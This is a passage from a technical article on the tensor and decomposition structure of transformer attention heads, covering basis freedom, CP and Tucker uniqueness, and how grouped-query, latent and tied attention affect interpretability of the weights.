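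A model that stores the QK tensor in another factored form lacks the internal coordinates that RoPE rotates. Klein and colleagues instead rotate the shared key coordinates in their architecture. This preserves the dependence on relative position but changes the rotation frequencies, so it isn't an exact rewriting of a model trained with ordinary RoPE.

### Other tensors that go by similar names

Several papers stack the weight matrices instead of their products. For each head, *TensorLLM* (2025) combines the query, key, value and transposed output matrices into a $d \times r \times 4$ tensor, then fits Tucker decompositions that share their bases across heads. Serret and colleagues describe larger stacks, the largest of which has five modes and contains the attention weights of every layer. The usual justification is that matrices of the same type in different heads of a layer are probably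 correlated.

The entries of such stacks depend on each head's internal coordinates. The 45-degree rotation in the toy layer changes the raw stack but not the QK tensor, so a decomposition of the raw stack can miss a term that two heads share. If the aim is to save memory, the decomposition is at worst somewhat less efficient. The problem is more serious for interpretation, because the terms may reflect a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the layer.

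Elhage and colleagues also describe attention with tensors, and their product is the one most likely to cause confusion. They write the output of a head as $(A \otimes W_{OV})$ applied to the token vectors (in the row-vector convention). The symbol $\otimes$ means that $A$ mixes the positions while $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position. Coordinate $a$ of token $j$ affects coordinate $c$ of output $i$ through the number $A_{ij}(W_{OV})_{ac}$. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 accepts, there are about 618 billion such numbers per head.

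The product $A \otimes W_{OV}$ depends on the input through $A$, so it isn't a tensor of model weights. For example, the second token's attention weights on the two tokens it can see might be 1/4 and 3/4 in one text and 1/2 and 1/2 in another. The product then differs between the texts, although $W_{OV}$ is the same. Unlike the OV tensor, which is a property of the model, $A \otimes W_{OV}$ describes what one head does on a particular input.

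The sum of these products over heads resembles a low-rank decomposition with $H$ terms, though the terms are made of matrices instead of the vectors in an SVD. *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability* notes the resemblance but judges it probably less useful than thinking of the layer as a sum of heads. The raw scores, before the mask and the softmax, form a matrix of rank at most $r$, but the attention patterns are not low-rank, as the same post claims they are. After exponentiation and causal masking, $A$ is a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal, so its rank is $N$, the full length of the text. Serret and colleagues report that the singular values of the exponentiated scores fall off fairly quickly in practice, so low-rank approximations can still work well. How well they work depends on the text and doesn't follow from the ranks of the weights.

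## Which factors the layer determines and which are arbitrary

Doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves a head unchanged, and so does rotating its internal coordinates by 45 degrees. Both are cases of one rule. Take any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $A$, and replace $W_Q$ by $W_QA$ and $W_K$ by $W_KA^{-\top}$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The QK matrix stays the same:

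$$(W_QA)(W_KA^{-\top})^\top = W_Q\,AA^{-1}\,W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top.$$

Likewise, a head's OV matrix stays the same under a change of basis that replaces $W_V$ with $W_VB$ and $W_O$ with $B^{-1}W_O$, for any invertible $B$.

The matrix $A$ has $r^2$ entries, and different choices of $A$ give different weights as long as the columns of $W_Q$ are linearly independent. Each head therefore has $r^2$ degrees of freedom for its query–key pair and another $r^2$ for its value–output pair. GPT-2 has 4,096 per pair and 98,304 per layer, which is one for every 24 attention parameters, and 1,179,648 across its 12 layers. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar count of over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. It also reports that applying such changes to pretrained GPT-2 models with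 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters left the outputs the same to machine precision.

### Why raw weights mislead

Only one parameter in 24 is arbitrary, but that is enough to make any single column of $W_Q$ arbitrary. For any nonzero vector in the space that the columns of $W_Q$ span, some $A$ will make it the first column. A column of $W_Q$ therefore means nothing by itself, unlike a neuron in a feed-forward layer, which people often study individually. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) explains that a neuron's weights can typically only be rescaled, while a head's weights can be transformed by any invertible matrix.

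Comparing whole matrices between heads doesn't help. Take the two heads from Cordonnier and colleagues that compute identical scores because their internal coordinates differ only by a rotation $R$. Let $r = 2$ and let $R$ be a quarter turn. If the first head's query matrix is $(q_1\,|\,q_2)$, the second head's is $(q_2\,|\,{-q_1})$. Flatten each matrix into one long vector and take the dot product:

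$$q_1\cdot q_2 - q_2\cdot q_1 = 0.$$

The cosine similarity of the two query matrices is zero for any $q_1$ and $q_2$. With $A = -I$ it would be $-1$. So two heads that attend identically can have query matrices that look the same, unrelated or opposite.

*When Are Two Networks the Same* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) requires any measure of similarity to ignore weight changes that don't change the function a network computes. The paper grants that comparing weights directly can work within a single training run, since an update doesn't arbitrarily reshuffle them, but it fails between separately trained models.

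Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, measured how much this matters in practice. They took small image and text classifiers with six layers and four heads per layer, then produced several versions of the first attention layer by repeatedly reinitialising it and training only that layer. The loss usually rises along the straight line between the weights of two versions, and the height of this barrier roughly measures how incompatible the weights are. Reordering the heads to match left about 62% to 91% of the original barrier. Aligning the coordinates inside each head as well left only 7% to 12%.

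Coordinates alone could cause such a barrier. Averaging a head with a copy whose query and key matrices both have flipped signs gives $W_Q = W_K = 0$, so the averaged head attends equally to every token, even though the two original heads compute the same function. Most of the apparent disagreement in these experiments came from differences in coordinates that don't change the function. The result doesn't extend to whole models. When Tran, Bui and colleagues retrained every layer on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, they found no low-loss straight path even after alignment.

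### Does training choose a basis?

Perhaps training prefers some meaningful basis even though the layer's output doesn't depend on it. For plain gradient descent there is a simple argument against this. If one rotates a head's initial weights, its gradients rotate in the same way, so every later step does too. Independent Gaussian initial weights are as probable as any rotated version of them. The trained $W_Q$ and $W_QR$ are therefore equally probable for every rotation $R$. (Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales the step of each weight separately. This breaks the argument, so trained columns may carry some trace of the optimiser.)

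Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show where the rest of the basis comes from. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In each head it keeps the matrix

$$W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$$

constant throughout training, and $W_V^\top W_V - W_OW_O^\top$ as well. Each is a symmetric $r \times r$ matrix, so for $r = 64$ it has 2,080 independent entries. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, near typical weights, every other conserved quantity is a function of these. The remaining 2,016 of the 4,096 degrees of freedom are rotations, which have no conserved quantity of their own.

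So under gradient flow, 2,080 numbers describing the internal basis keep the values set by the random initial weights, whatever the training data. Real training takes finite steps, so the conservation is no longer exact. When Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it held approximately while the model learned but deteriorated for some blocks of parameters in long runs.

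### The SVD as a convention

If the conserved matrix happens to be zero, then $W_Q^\top W_Q = W_K^\top W_K$. Some rotation $R$ makes this common matrix diagonal. The columns of $W_QR$ are then perpendicular to each other, so are those of $W_KR$, and corresponding columns have equal lengths. This is the singular value decomposition, split evenly between the two sides:

$$W_QR = U\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad W_KR = V\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad W_{QK} = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

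Even if the conserved matrix isn't zero, some $A$ brings the factors into this form. For $r = 64$, the form imposes 2,016 equations to make the query directions perpendicular, another 2,016 for the key directions, and 64 for equal lengths. The total is 4,096, which is the number of degrees of freedom in $A$. Whoever uses the SVD adds these conditions, and they are just enough to make it unique (up to signs, when the singular values differ).

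Other sets of 4,096 conditions also fix the basis. For example, if the first 64 rows of $W_Q$ form an invertible matrix, we can choose $A$ to turn them into the identity matrix. The resulting basis is unique, but that is no reason to think its columns are the units of computation. The SVD is a much nicer convention, but its uniqueness is no better evidence that the singular vectors are those units.

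It also depends on what counts as perpendicular in the $d$-dimensional space of token vectors. Models usually multiply each coordinate of a token by a learned gain before attention, and one can fold the gain into the weights or leave it out. Take the matrix from the earlier SVD example and suppose that the second key coordinate has a gain of 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&2\\1&-1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2&4\\1&-2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

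Both matrices describe the same head, but their singular vectors differ because the rows are perpendicular only in the original matrix. Experiments are needed to determine whether the singular vectors of real heads match anything the model uses.

### Kruskal's condition

A three-way tensor can have a unique CP decomposition without any added conditions. Joseph Kruskal found the best-known criterion for this in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which Domanov and De Lathauwer define as the largest number $k$ such that any $k$ columns are linearly independent. (For the ordinary rank, one independent set of that size is enough.) Write the three factor matrices of a CP decomposition with $R$ terms as $M$, $B$ and $C$. If

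$$k_M + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2,$$

then no other decomposition with $R$ terms exists, apart from reordering the terms and moving scale between the vectors of a term.

The head-by-head form of attention always fails Kruskal's condition when $r$ is at least 2. It has $R = Hr$ terms, and all $r$ terms of a head have the same head loading. Two equal columns are dependent, so $k_M = 1$. The other two k-ranks can't exceed the number of terms, so the sum is at most $2Hr + 1$, whatever the queries and keys are. The condition requires at least $2Hr + 2$. Other decompositions do exist, because any $A$ gives one. Failing the condition wouldn't prove this by itself, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

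The three-term form of the toy layer satisfies the uniqueness condition. Its head loadings are $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Any two of them are independent, but three vectors with two entries each can't be, so $k_M = 2$. The three query directions are independent, and so are the three key directions, so the other two k-ranks are 3. The k-ranks sum to $2 + 3 + 3 = 8$, which meets the required $2\cdot3 + 2 = 8$. Any split of this tensor into three terms therefore includes the one that acts equally in both heads, whatever internal coordinates the heads use.

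### Unique blocks

The heads can be unique as blocks even though the factors inside them are not. De Lathauwer proved in 2008 that in a sum of $R$ blocks $a_t\circ(B_tC_t^\top)$, the matrices $B_tC_t^\top$ are unique up to order and scale under two conditions. No two of the vectors $a_t$ may be multiples of each other, and the concatenated matrices $(B_1|\cdots|B_R)$ and $(C_1|\cdots|C_R)$ must both have linearly independent columns. An eigenvalue decomposition can then recover the matrices $B_tC_t^\top$.

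For attention, the $a_t$ are the head loadings $u_h$, which point along different axes, so the first condition always holds. The second requires the concatenated $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have rank $Hr$. Random weights satisfy this with probability one whenever $Hr \le d$.

It may seem odd to need a theorem for this, since the heads are just the slices of the QK tensor. But suppose that someone scrambles a GPT-2-sized layer and hands over only 12 independent weighted sums of its 12 QK matrices. Take two of them, with weights $\alpha_h$ and $\beta_h$, and multiply one by the inverse of the other:

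$$\Big(\sum_h \alpha_hW_{QK}^h\Big)\Big(\sum_h \beta_hW_{QK}^h\Big)^{-1} = W_Q\,\Lambda\,W_Q^{-1}.$$

Here $W_Q$ is the concatenated $768 \times 768$ query matrix and $\Lambda$ is diagonal, with the ratio $\alpha_h/\beta_h$ repeated 64 times for each head. This assumes that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are invertible and that no $\beta_h$ is zero. If no two heads have the same ratio, the eigenvalues form 12 groups of 64 equal values, and the eigenvectors in each group span the space from which one head computes its queries. Because the eigenvalues in a group are equal, they don't determine a basis within that space, which is the change-of-basis freedom again.

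The blocks can be unique even when $Hr > d$. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that with random factors, $H$ blocks of rank $r$ in an $H \times d \times d$ tensor are unique with probability one if $H \le (d-r)^2$. At GPT-2's size, $(d-r)^2$ is 495,616.

### Why the shortest exact decomposition keeps heads apart

Fitting an exact CP decomposition to a typical trained layer can't reveal terms that several heads share, although fitting one to the toy layer does.

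Suppose that $Hr = d$ and that the concatenated $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both invertible. Take any exact CP decomposition of the QK tensor with $d$ terms, and call its factor matrices $M$, $B$ and $C$. Each QK matrix then has two expressions,

$$W_{QK}^h = W_QP_hW_K^\top = BD_hC^\top,$$

where $P_h$ is diagonal with ones in the $r$ positions belonging to head $h$ and zeros elsewhere, and $D_h$ is diagonal with row $h$ of $M$ on its diagonal.

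Add these up over all heads. The $P_h$ sum to the identity, so with $D = \sum_h D_h$,

$$S = \sum_h W_{QK}^h = W_QW_K^\top = BDC^\top.$$

The matrix $S$ is invertible, so $B$, $D$ and $C$ must be invertible too. Now multiply each QK matrix by $S^{-1}$ on the right, using both expressions:

$$W_{QK}^hS^{-1} = W_QP_hW_Q^{-1} = B\,(D_hD^{-1})\,B^{-1}.$$

A matrix's eigenvalues don't depend on how we diagonalise it. The eigenvalues are ones and zeros on the left and the ratios $m_{ht}/\sum_g m_{gt}$ on the right, so each ratio must be 0 or 1. This ratio is the share of term $t$'s total loading that falls in head $h$. Each term's shares sum to 1 over the heads, so exactly one head has share 1, and the term acts only in that head.

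The $r$ query directions of the terms in head $h$ all lie in the column space of $W_Q^h$, so the decomposition is just the trained weights after a change of basis in each head. Converting a trained layer of this kind exactly to the collaborative form of Cordonnier and colleagues, with $R = d$ shared dimensions, still leaves each of those dimensions belonging to one head.

This leaves three ways for structure across heads to show up in a CP decomposition.

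One is rank deficiency. In the toy layer, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have rank 3 instead of 4, so the theorem doesn't apply.

An approximate decomposition can show what the heads have in common better than an exact one. A small change to one query direction raised the toy layer's CP rank from 3 to 4. If the key direction changes as well, so that head 2's first term is $(e_1+0.01e_3)\circ(e_2+0.01e_4)$ instead of $e_1\circ e_2$, both concatenated matrices become invertible, and no exact four-term decomposition has a term shared between the heads. The old three terms, including the shared one, still match the layer to within 0.01 per entry.

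The third is to allow more terms than the minimum. Five terms can represent the changed layer exactly and keep $(1,1)\circ e_1\circ e_2$ among them. The other four are the two old single-head terms and two small corrections in head 2, $(0,1)\circ e_1\circ 0.01e_4$ and $(0,1)\circ 0.01e_3\circ(e_2+0.01e_4)$. But then

$$(1,1)\circ e_1\circ e_2 + (0,1)\circ e_1\circ 0.01e_4 = (1,0)\circ e_1\circ e_2 + (0,1)\circ e_1\circ(e_2+0.01e_4),$$

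which gives another exact five-term decomposition, this time with no shared term. Exactness can't choose between the two. Something else has to, such as a preference for small corrections, and then the answer depends on that preference as well as on the weights.

### What softmax adds

For typical weights, softmax ensures that two different pairs of tensors make the layer compute different functions. Otherwise, even the QK and OV matrices would be partly arbitrary.

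Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that heads with different QK matrices are linearly independent as functions. Precisely, if the QK matrices are all distinct and

$$\sum_h \mathrm{softmax}\big(XW_{QK}^hX^\top\big)\,X\,W_{OV}^h = 0$$

for every input $X$ of every length, then every OV matrix is zero. (The factor $1/\sqrt r$ makes no difference here.) The proof multiplies out the denominators of the softmax, which leaves a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients. Exponentials with different exponents can't cancel each other for all inputs.

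A small case gives the flavour. Let a token attend to two others, with scores $(0,2)$ in one head and $(0,0)$ in another. The weights on the second token are 0.88 and 0.50, which average to 0.69. A head whose QK matrix is the average of the two has scores $(0,1)$ and puts a weight of 0.73 on that token. Mixing QK matrices doesn't mix attention patterns, so no one can trade two heads for two blends of them. (Without the softmax it would be possible.)

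If two layers compute the same function, their difference is a sum of heads that equals zero, so each head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same QK matrix and the same OV matrix. Tran, Vo and colleagues conclude that the layers can differ only in the order of their heads and in the two invertible matrices in each head. Their theorem assumes that the head dimension is at most $d$, that every QK and OV matrix has rank $r$, and that the QK matrices within each layer are distinct. The theorem covers attention without a causal mask, but it also holds with one, because the last token of a text attends to every token either way, and without a mask any token can be put last.

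Their interpretation that "each individual head plays its own unique role" overstates the theorem. Two heads whose QK matrices differ only in the tenth decimal place are independent under the theorem, but in practice they do the same job.

When two QK matrices are exactly equal, the layer does not determine the heads. *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) groups such heads into clusters and describes each cluster by the sum of its OV matrices. The example from Cordonnier and colleagues is a cluster of two. One can move part of the OV matrix from one head to the other without changing the output, provided both matrices keep rank at most $r$. It then makes no sense to ask, for example, which of the two heads copies names. If the QK matrices are merely close, moving a modest amount changes the output only slightly, but the exact theorem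 does not show this.

RoPE makes the query–key freedom much smaller. Its rotation sits between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so $A$ cancels only if it commutes with the rotation at every distance. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that for typical weights, the matrices that qualify consist of $r/2$ blocks of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} a&-b\\b&a \end{pmatrix},$$

one for each pair of internal coordinates that RoPE rotates together. With $r = 64$, this leaves 64 degrees of freedom instead of 4,096. The value–output side keeps all of its freedom. In a model with RoPE, then, it does make sense to ask what a particular pair of query coordinates is for, because each pair rotates at its own frequency and can't mix with the others. A single coordinate within the pair is still arbitrary.

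### Biases and normalisation

The key bias in GPT-2 has no effect because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, which softmax cancels. Its gradient is therefore zero, and plain gradient descent would leave it at its initial value, so its values in a trained model carry no information about the head. With RoPE, the key bias adds $x_iW_QR_\Delta b_K^\top$ to a score. This term depends on the distance $\Delta$ to the attended token, so it does not cancel.

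The value bias is also redundant. The weights in each row of the attention pattern sum to 1, so averaging the value vectors leaves a constant $b_V$ unchanged. The head therefore adds the same vector $b_VW_O$ to every token, and the layer's output bias can include that vector instead.

Normalisation layers make further parts of the weights irrelevant. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each attention layer. It subtracts from each token vector the mean of its $d$ coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies the gain and a bias. Fold the gain and the bias into the weights, so that the input is the normalised vector $\hat x$, whose coordinates sum to zero. If one now adds the same number $c$ to every entry in a column of $W_Q$, the query coordinate changes by

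$$c\,(\hat x_1 + \cdots + \hat x_d) = 0.$$

The mean of each column of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore has no effect, which makes 2,304 numbers per layer arbitrary in GPT-2. The mean of each row of $W_O$ has no effect either, because another LayerNorm is applied before any later part of the model uses the result. Large column means can spoil a decomposition by making the leading singular vectors point along $(1,1,\ldots,1)$, a direction in which no normalised token has any component. Subtracting the means first avoids this.

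Tran, Bui and colleagues centre the QK matrix in a similar way when they match heads, though they justify it by the softmax. Centring leaves the attention pattern unchanged only when the coordinates sum to the same value for every attended token, as they do after LayerNorm's centring.

Centring also affects the single-head result. In GPT-2 the keys now come from a 767-dimensional space, so the 768 columns of $W_K$ can't be independent. The queries also lose a dimension, but the query bias restores it as an extra row of $W_Q$. The result needs only one invertible side. If the 768 query directions of the terms are independent, we can multiply $W_{QK}^h = BD_hC^\top$ by $B^{-1}$ on the left. Row $t$ of the product is $m_{ht}c_t^\top$, which is also a combination of the columns of $W_K^h$. So a term can act in two heads only if its key direction $c_t$ lies in the column space of $W_K^h$ for both.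 Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 767-dimensional space have no direction in common, so with typical weights every term still acts in one head.

Some models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so every direction matters. Tran, Bui and colleagues point to a finding by Theus and colleagues that one can rotate the entire space of token vectors in these models without changing the output, provided that every layer's weights rotate to match. The gains must first be folded into the weights. With LayerNorm, a rotation requires rewriting the model, although *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) notes that reordering the coordinates works directly. A rotation changes the individual entries of a QK matrix, so they are arbitrary too. The matrix's singular values stay the same, and its singular vectors rotate with the tokens.

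### A test for any reading of the weights

These results suggest a quick test for any proposed interpretation of a head. The test is to draw a random invertible $A$ and $B$ for each head, transform the weights (and any biases) accordingly, confirm that the model's outputs are the same up to rounding, and then repeat the analysis. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the choice of coordinates, which the layer does not determine.

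It is worth trying general invertible matrices as well as rotations, since some quantities survive only the rotations:

| Quantity | After a rotation inside a head | After any invertible change |
|---|---|---|
| One column of $W_Q$ | changes | changes |
| Cosine similarity of two heads' raw query matrices | changes | changes |
| Length of a query vector | same | changes |
| Variances from a principal component analysis of a head's queries | same | changes |
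| Accuracy of the best linear classifier on a head's queries | same | same |
| Space spanned by the columns of $W_Q^h$ | same | same |
| Singular values and vectors of the QK matrix | same | same |
| Attention pattern | same | same |
| Head loadings in a unique CP decomposition of the QK tensor, up to order and scale | same | same |

The architecture restricts which random matrices can be used. With RoPE, $A$ may only contain the $2\times2$ blocks above. In grouped-query attention, where several heads use the same keys and values, Nguyen and Montúfar show that those heads must also share one $A$ and one $B$.

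Many natural claims about a head's weights depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. In a model without RoPE, these include "dimension 17 of this head's queries detects verbs" and any ranking of dimensions by the size of their weights. A claim about dimension 17 can sometimes be restated as a claim about scores, such as that the head gives higher scores to certain tokens when the attending token is a verb. The restated claim is about the QK matrix, which a change of basis doesn't affect, and it can be checked on text.

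However, the test is easy to pass. Anything computed from the QK and OV matrices alone passes it, including the silly convention that turns the first 64 rows of $W_Q$ into the identity.

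## How sharing or tying parameters changes the decomposition

So far every head has had its own four matrices, but in most current models, heads share some of them. Serret and colleagues describe grouped-query attention, in which several heads use the same keys and values, as nearly universal among modern open-source models. Other designs share more, or tie the matrices within a head to each other. Most of these constraints make the weights less arbitrary, because changing the coordinates of one matrix also changes every other matrix that shares them. Some also produce terms that act in several heads because of the architecture rather than training.

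### One set of keys for several heads

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. In standard attention, this KV cache holds $2Hr$ numbers per token in every layer. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by dividing the $H$ heads into $n_{KV}$ groups. The heads in each group share one key matrix $K_g$ and one value matrix $V_g$, but each head keeps its own query and output matrices. Multi-query attention is the extreme case with a single group.

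Klein and colleagues train a Llama-style model of this kind with a billion parameters. It has $d = 2048$, $H = 32$, $r = 64$ and $n_{KV} = 8$, so four heads share each key matrix and the cache needs 1,024 numbers per token instead of 4,096. The QK tensor of a layer is

$$\mathcal{T}_{QK} = \sum_{g=1}^{n_{KV}}\ \sum_{h \in g} u_h \circ \big(W_Q^h K_g^\top\big).$$

The concatenated key matrix still has 2,048 columns, but only 512 are distinct. Klein and colleagues conclude that the Tucker ranks are at most $(H, d, r\,n_{KV})$, which is $(32, 2048, 512)$ here. For multi-query attention, this bound becomes $(H, d, r)$. In the OV tensor, the value mode has the reduced rank.

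So a layer of this model scores an earlier token using only 512 linear combinations of its 2,048 coordinates. The remaining 1,536 dimensions don't affect how strongly any of the 32 heads attends to that token. This is true in any basis, whereas a standard layer with $Hr = d$ typically uses all $d$ dimensions for scoring.

Nguyen and Montúfar showed that all heads in a group must also share one change of basis $A$. This reduces the count of arbitrary numbers on the query–key side from 131,072 to 32,768 and makes query matrices comparable within a group. If two heads in a group have the same QK matrix, then $W_Q^1K_g^\top = W_Q^2K_g^\top$, and since the columns of $K_g$ are typically linearly independent, $W_Q^1 = W_Q^2$. A group therefore can't contain two heads like those in the earlier example, which attend identically but have query matrices with a cosine similarity of zero.

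Cosine similarity between query matrices is still a poor measure when the heads differ. Suppose $r = 2$ and two query matrices each have a single nonzero row, in the same position, equal to $(1,1)$ in one head and $(1,-1)$ in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0. Halving the second query coordinate in both heads and doubling the second column of $K_g$ leaves the scores unchanged, but the rows become $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,-\tfrac12)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. It is safer to compare the QK matrices, or to fix the basis first, for instance by making the columns of $K_g$ orthonormal. The basis can still be rotated, but this rotates both heads' queries together and doesn't affect their cosine similarity.

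Shared keys have a less welcome effect on CP decompositions. Take a group of two heads with $r = 1$, query directions $q_1$ and $q_2$, and a common key direction $k$. Then

$$(1,0)\circ q_1\circ k + (0,1)\circ q_2\circ k \;=\; (1,1)\circ\tfrac12(q_1+q_2)\circ k + (1,-1)\circ\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)\circ k.$$

Both sides have two terms, which is the minimum if $q_1$ and $q_2$ are independent. Each term on the left belongs to one head, while each term on the right acts in both heads. Any other pair of independent head loadings would also work, with suitable query directions.

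For a standard layer with $Hr = d$ and typical weights, each term in the shortest exact CP decomposition acts in only one head. When groups of heads share keys, only the query side is invertible. The argument for that case shows that a term can act in two heads only if its key direction lies in the key space of both. Two groups typically have no key direction in common, so each term in the shortest decomposition stays within one group, but its loadings on the heads in that group are arbitrary. If a CP decomposition of a Llama-style layer has terms spread over four neighbouring heads, it may therefore only have recovered the grouping. Fitting the same decomposition to random weights with the same grouping would be a good control.

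One can avoid the problem by not splitting the head mode from the query mode. Write $k_{g\ell}$ for column $\ell$ of $K_g$. The tensor is then a sum of 512 blocks,

$$\mathcal{T}_{QK} = \sum_{g,\ell}\Big(\sum_{h\in g}u_h\circ q_{h\ell}\Big)\circ k_{g\ell},$$

each of which pairs one key direction with a small table that lists, head by head, the query direction that looks for it. The choice of key directions within a group still depends on $A$.

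### One latent space for all heads

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024. It compresses each token to a short latent vector and computes the keys and values of all heads from that. In row-vector form,

$$W_Q^h = D_QU_Q^h, \qquad W_K^h = D_KU_K^h, \qquad W_V^h = D_KU_V^h.$$

All heads share the down-projections $D_Q$ and $D_K$, which have $c_Q$ and $c_K$ columns. Each head has its own up-projections, written $U$, with $r$ columns. The cache needs only the latent vector $xD_K$. Multiplying out gives

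$$W_{QK}^h = D_Q\,\big(U_Q^hU_K^{h\top}\big)\,D_K^\top,$$

which is a Tucker decomposition with the down-projections as bases and the small matrices in brackets as slices of the core. Klein and colleagues give its Tucker ranks as at most $(H, c_Q, c_K)$. In the OV tensor only the value mode shrinks, to $c_K$, because the output matrices remain full size.

These designs can differ even when their Tucker ranks are the same. Klein and colleagues point out that, at GPT-2's size, grouped-query attention with two groups has the same ranks, $(12, 768, 128)$, as latent attention with $c_Q = 768$ and $c_K = 128$. Each head in the grouped layer is limited to one of two fixed 64-dimensional key spaces, while a head in the latent layer can use any 64-dimensional subspace of the 128 shared dimensions. Latent attention can reproduce the QK tensor of any such grouped layer by placing the two key matrices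 side by side in $D_K$ and using $U_K^h$ to select one of them for each head, but the grouped layer can't in general reproduce the QK tensor of a latent layer.

This flexibility makes more of the coordinates arbitrary. Each head again has its own $A$, because it has its own up-projections. We can also replace $D_K$ by $D_KL$ and every $U_K^h$ and $U_V^h$ by $L^{-1}U_K^h$ and $L^{-1}U_V^h$, for any invertible $c_K \times c_K$ matrix $L$, without changing the layer's output. A single latent coordinate therefore has no meaning. (Normalising the latent vector would restrict $L$ much further.) The space spanned by the columns of $D_K$ is still meaningful, because it contains everything about an earlier token that any head in the layer can use, for scoring or for copying.

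Latent attention may also have fewer rank-one terms than internal dimensions. With $c_Q = c_K = 128$ and GPT-2's 12 heads, the trained weights give a CP decomposition with 768 terms. The concatenated query matrix has rank 128, so the earlier lower bound no longer shows that all 768 are needed. Counting parameters gives a better bound. Each slice of the core is a $128\times128$ matrix of rank 64, which has 12,288 degrees of freedom, so 12 slices have 147,456. A rank-one term has $12+128+128-2 = 266$ degrees of freedom, so a typical layer needs at least 555 terms. If it needs fewer than 768, some terms must act in more than one head, because heads with no terms in common would need 64 each. Parameter counting alone doesn't determine where the CP rank falls between 555 and 768.

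None of these designs compresses the head mode, as Klein and colleagues emphasise. Their own architecture, Tucker attention, does. It trains the factors of a Tucker decomposition directly, with ranks $(r_1, r_2, r_3)$ that the designer picks. The QK matrix of head $h$ is

$$W_{QK}^h = B\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{r_1}a_{hp}G_p\Big)C^\top,$$

where $B$ and $C$ are the query and key bases, $G_1,\dots,G_{r_1}$ are the slices of the core and $a_{hp}$ are the entries of the head basis. With $r_1 = 8$, the 12 heads of a GPT-2 layer would all be mixtures of the same eight matrices. Ranks of $(8, 128, 64)$ need 213,088 parameters for the QK tensor, compared with 1,179,648 in the standard layer.

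The eight matrices in the trained weights are one of many possible bases for the eight-dimensional space they span. The space is a property of the layer, but the choice of basis is arbitrary, so the matrices are not basic operations from which the heads are built. One can mix them with any invertible $8\times8$ matrix and undo the mixing in the numbers $a_{hp}$. Together with changes to the other two bases, this makes 20,544 of the parameters arbitrary, or about one in ten, compared with one in 24 for standard attention.

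### Ties inside a head

A head can also use the same matrix for more than one projection. The Reformer, a 2020 transformer for long texts, uses one matrix for both queries and keys. CRATE is a "white-box" transformer derived from a compression objective, and in that derivation each head uses a single matrix for queries, keys, values and output.

If the query and key projections share weights, so that $W_Q = W_K = W$, the QK matrix is $WW^\top$. This matrix is symmetric, so the score from token $i$ to token $j$ equals the score from $j$ to $i$. It is also positive semidefinite, so a token's score with itself is never negative, because $xWW^\top x^\top$ is the squared length of $xW$.

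If such a head makes "in" attend to an earlier "keep", it also makes "keep" attend to an earlier "in", as far as the token identities go. The causal mask allows only one of these in any given text, but both orders occur across different texts. The head must also give at least one token in any pair a self-score at least as high as the score between the two. The Reformer works around this by letting a token attend to itself only when there is nothing else to attend to.

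When $W_Q = W_K$, each direction serves as both query and key, and the CP decomposition becomes $\sum u_h\circ w_{h\ell}\circ w_{h\ell}$. A change of basis must then satisfy $AA^\top = I$, which leaves only rotations and reflections, or 2,016 degrees of freedom per head for $r = 64$. Query lengths and the principal components of a head's queries, which a general change of basis would alter, become properties of the layer. Tying removes exactly the freedom that the random initial weights would otherwise determine under gradient flow, because the conserved matrix $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$ is now zero.

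Adding a skew-symmetric part could make the symmetric scores directional again. For example, one could use $W(I+S)W^\top$, where $S$ is a skew-symmetric $r\times r$ matrix, meaning that it changes sign when transposed. The $S$ term adds opposite amounts to the score of $i$ for $j$ and the score of $j$ for $i$. It leaves every self-score unchanged because $xWSW^\top x^\top$ is always zero.

*Your Query Is My Key* (2026) proposes tying heads in a ring instead, with each head using the next head's query matrix as its key matrix. This saves as many parameters as query = key without forcing the scores to be symmetric. It also links the coordinate changes that leave the heads' QK matrices unchanged. If head $h$ has QK matrix $W_hW_{h+1}^\top$, then changing $W_h$ to $W_hA$ requires changing $W_{h+1}$ to $W_{h+1}A^{-\top}$, then $W_{h+2}$ to $W_{h+2}A$, and so on around the ring. If the number of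 heads is even, $A$ can be any invertible matrix, and choosing it for one head determines the change for all the others; if the number is odd, the changes are consistent around the ring only when $A = A^{-\top}$, which limits $A$ to rotations and reflections.

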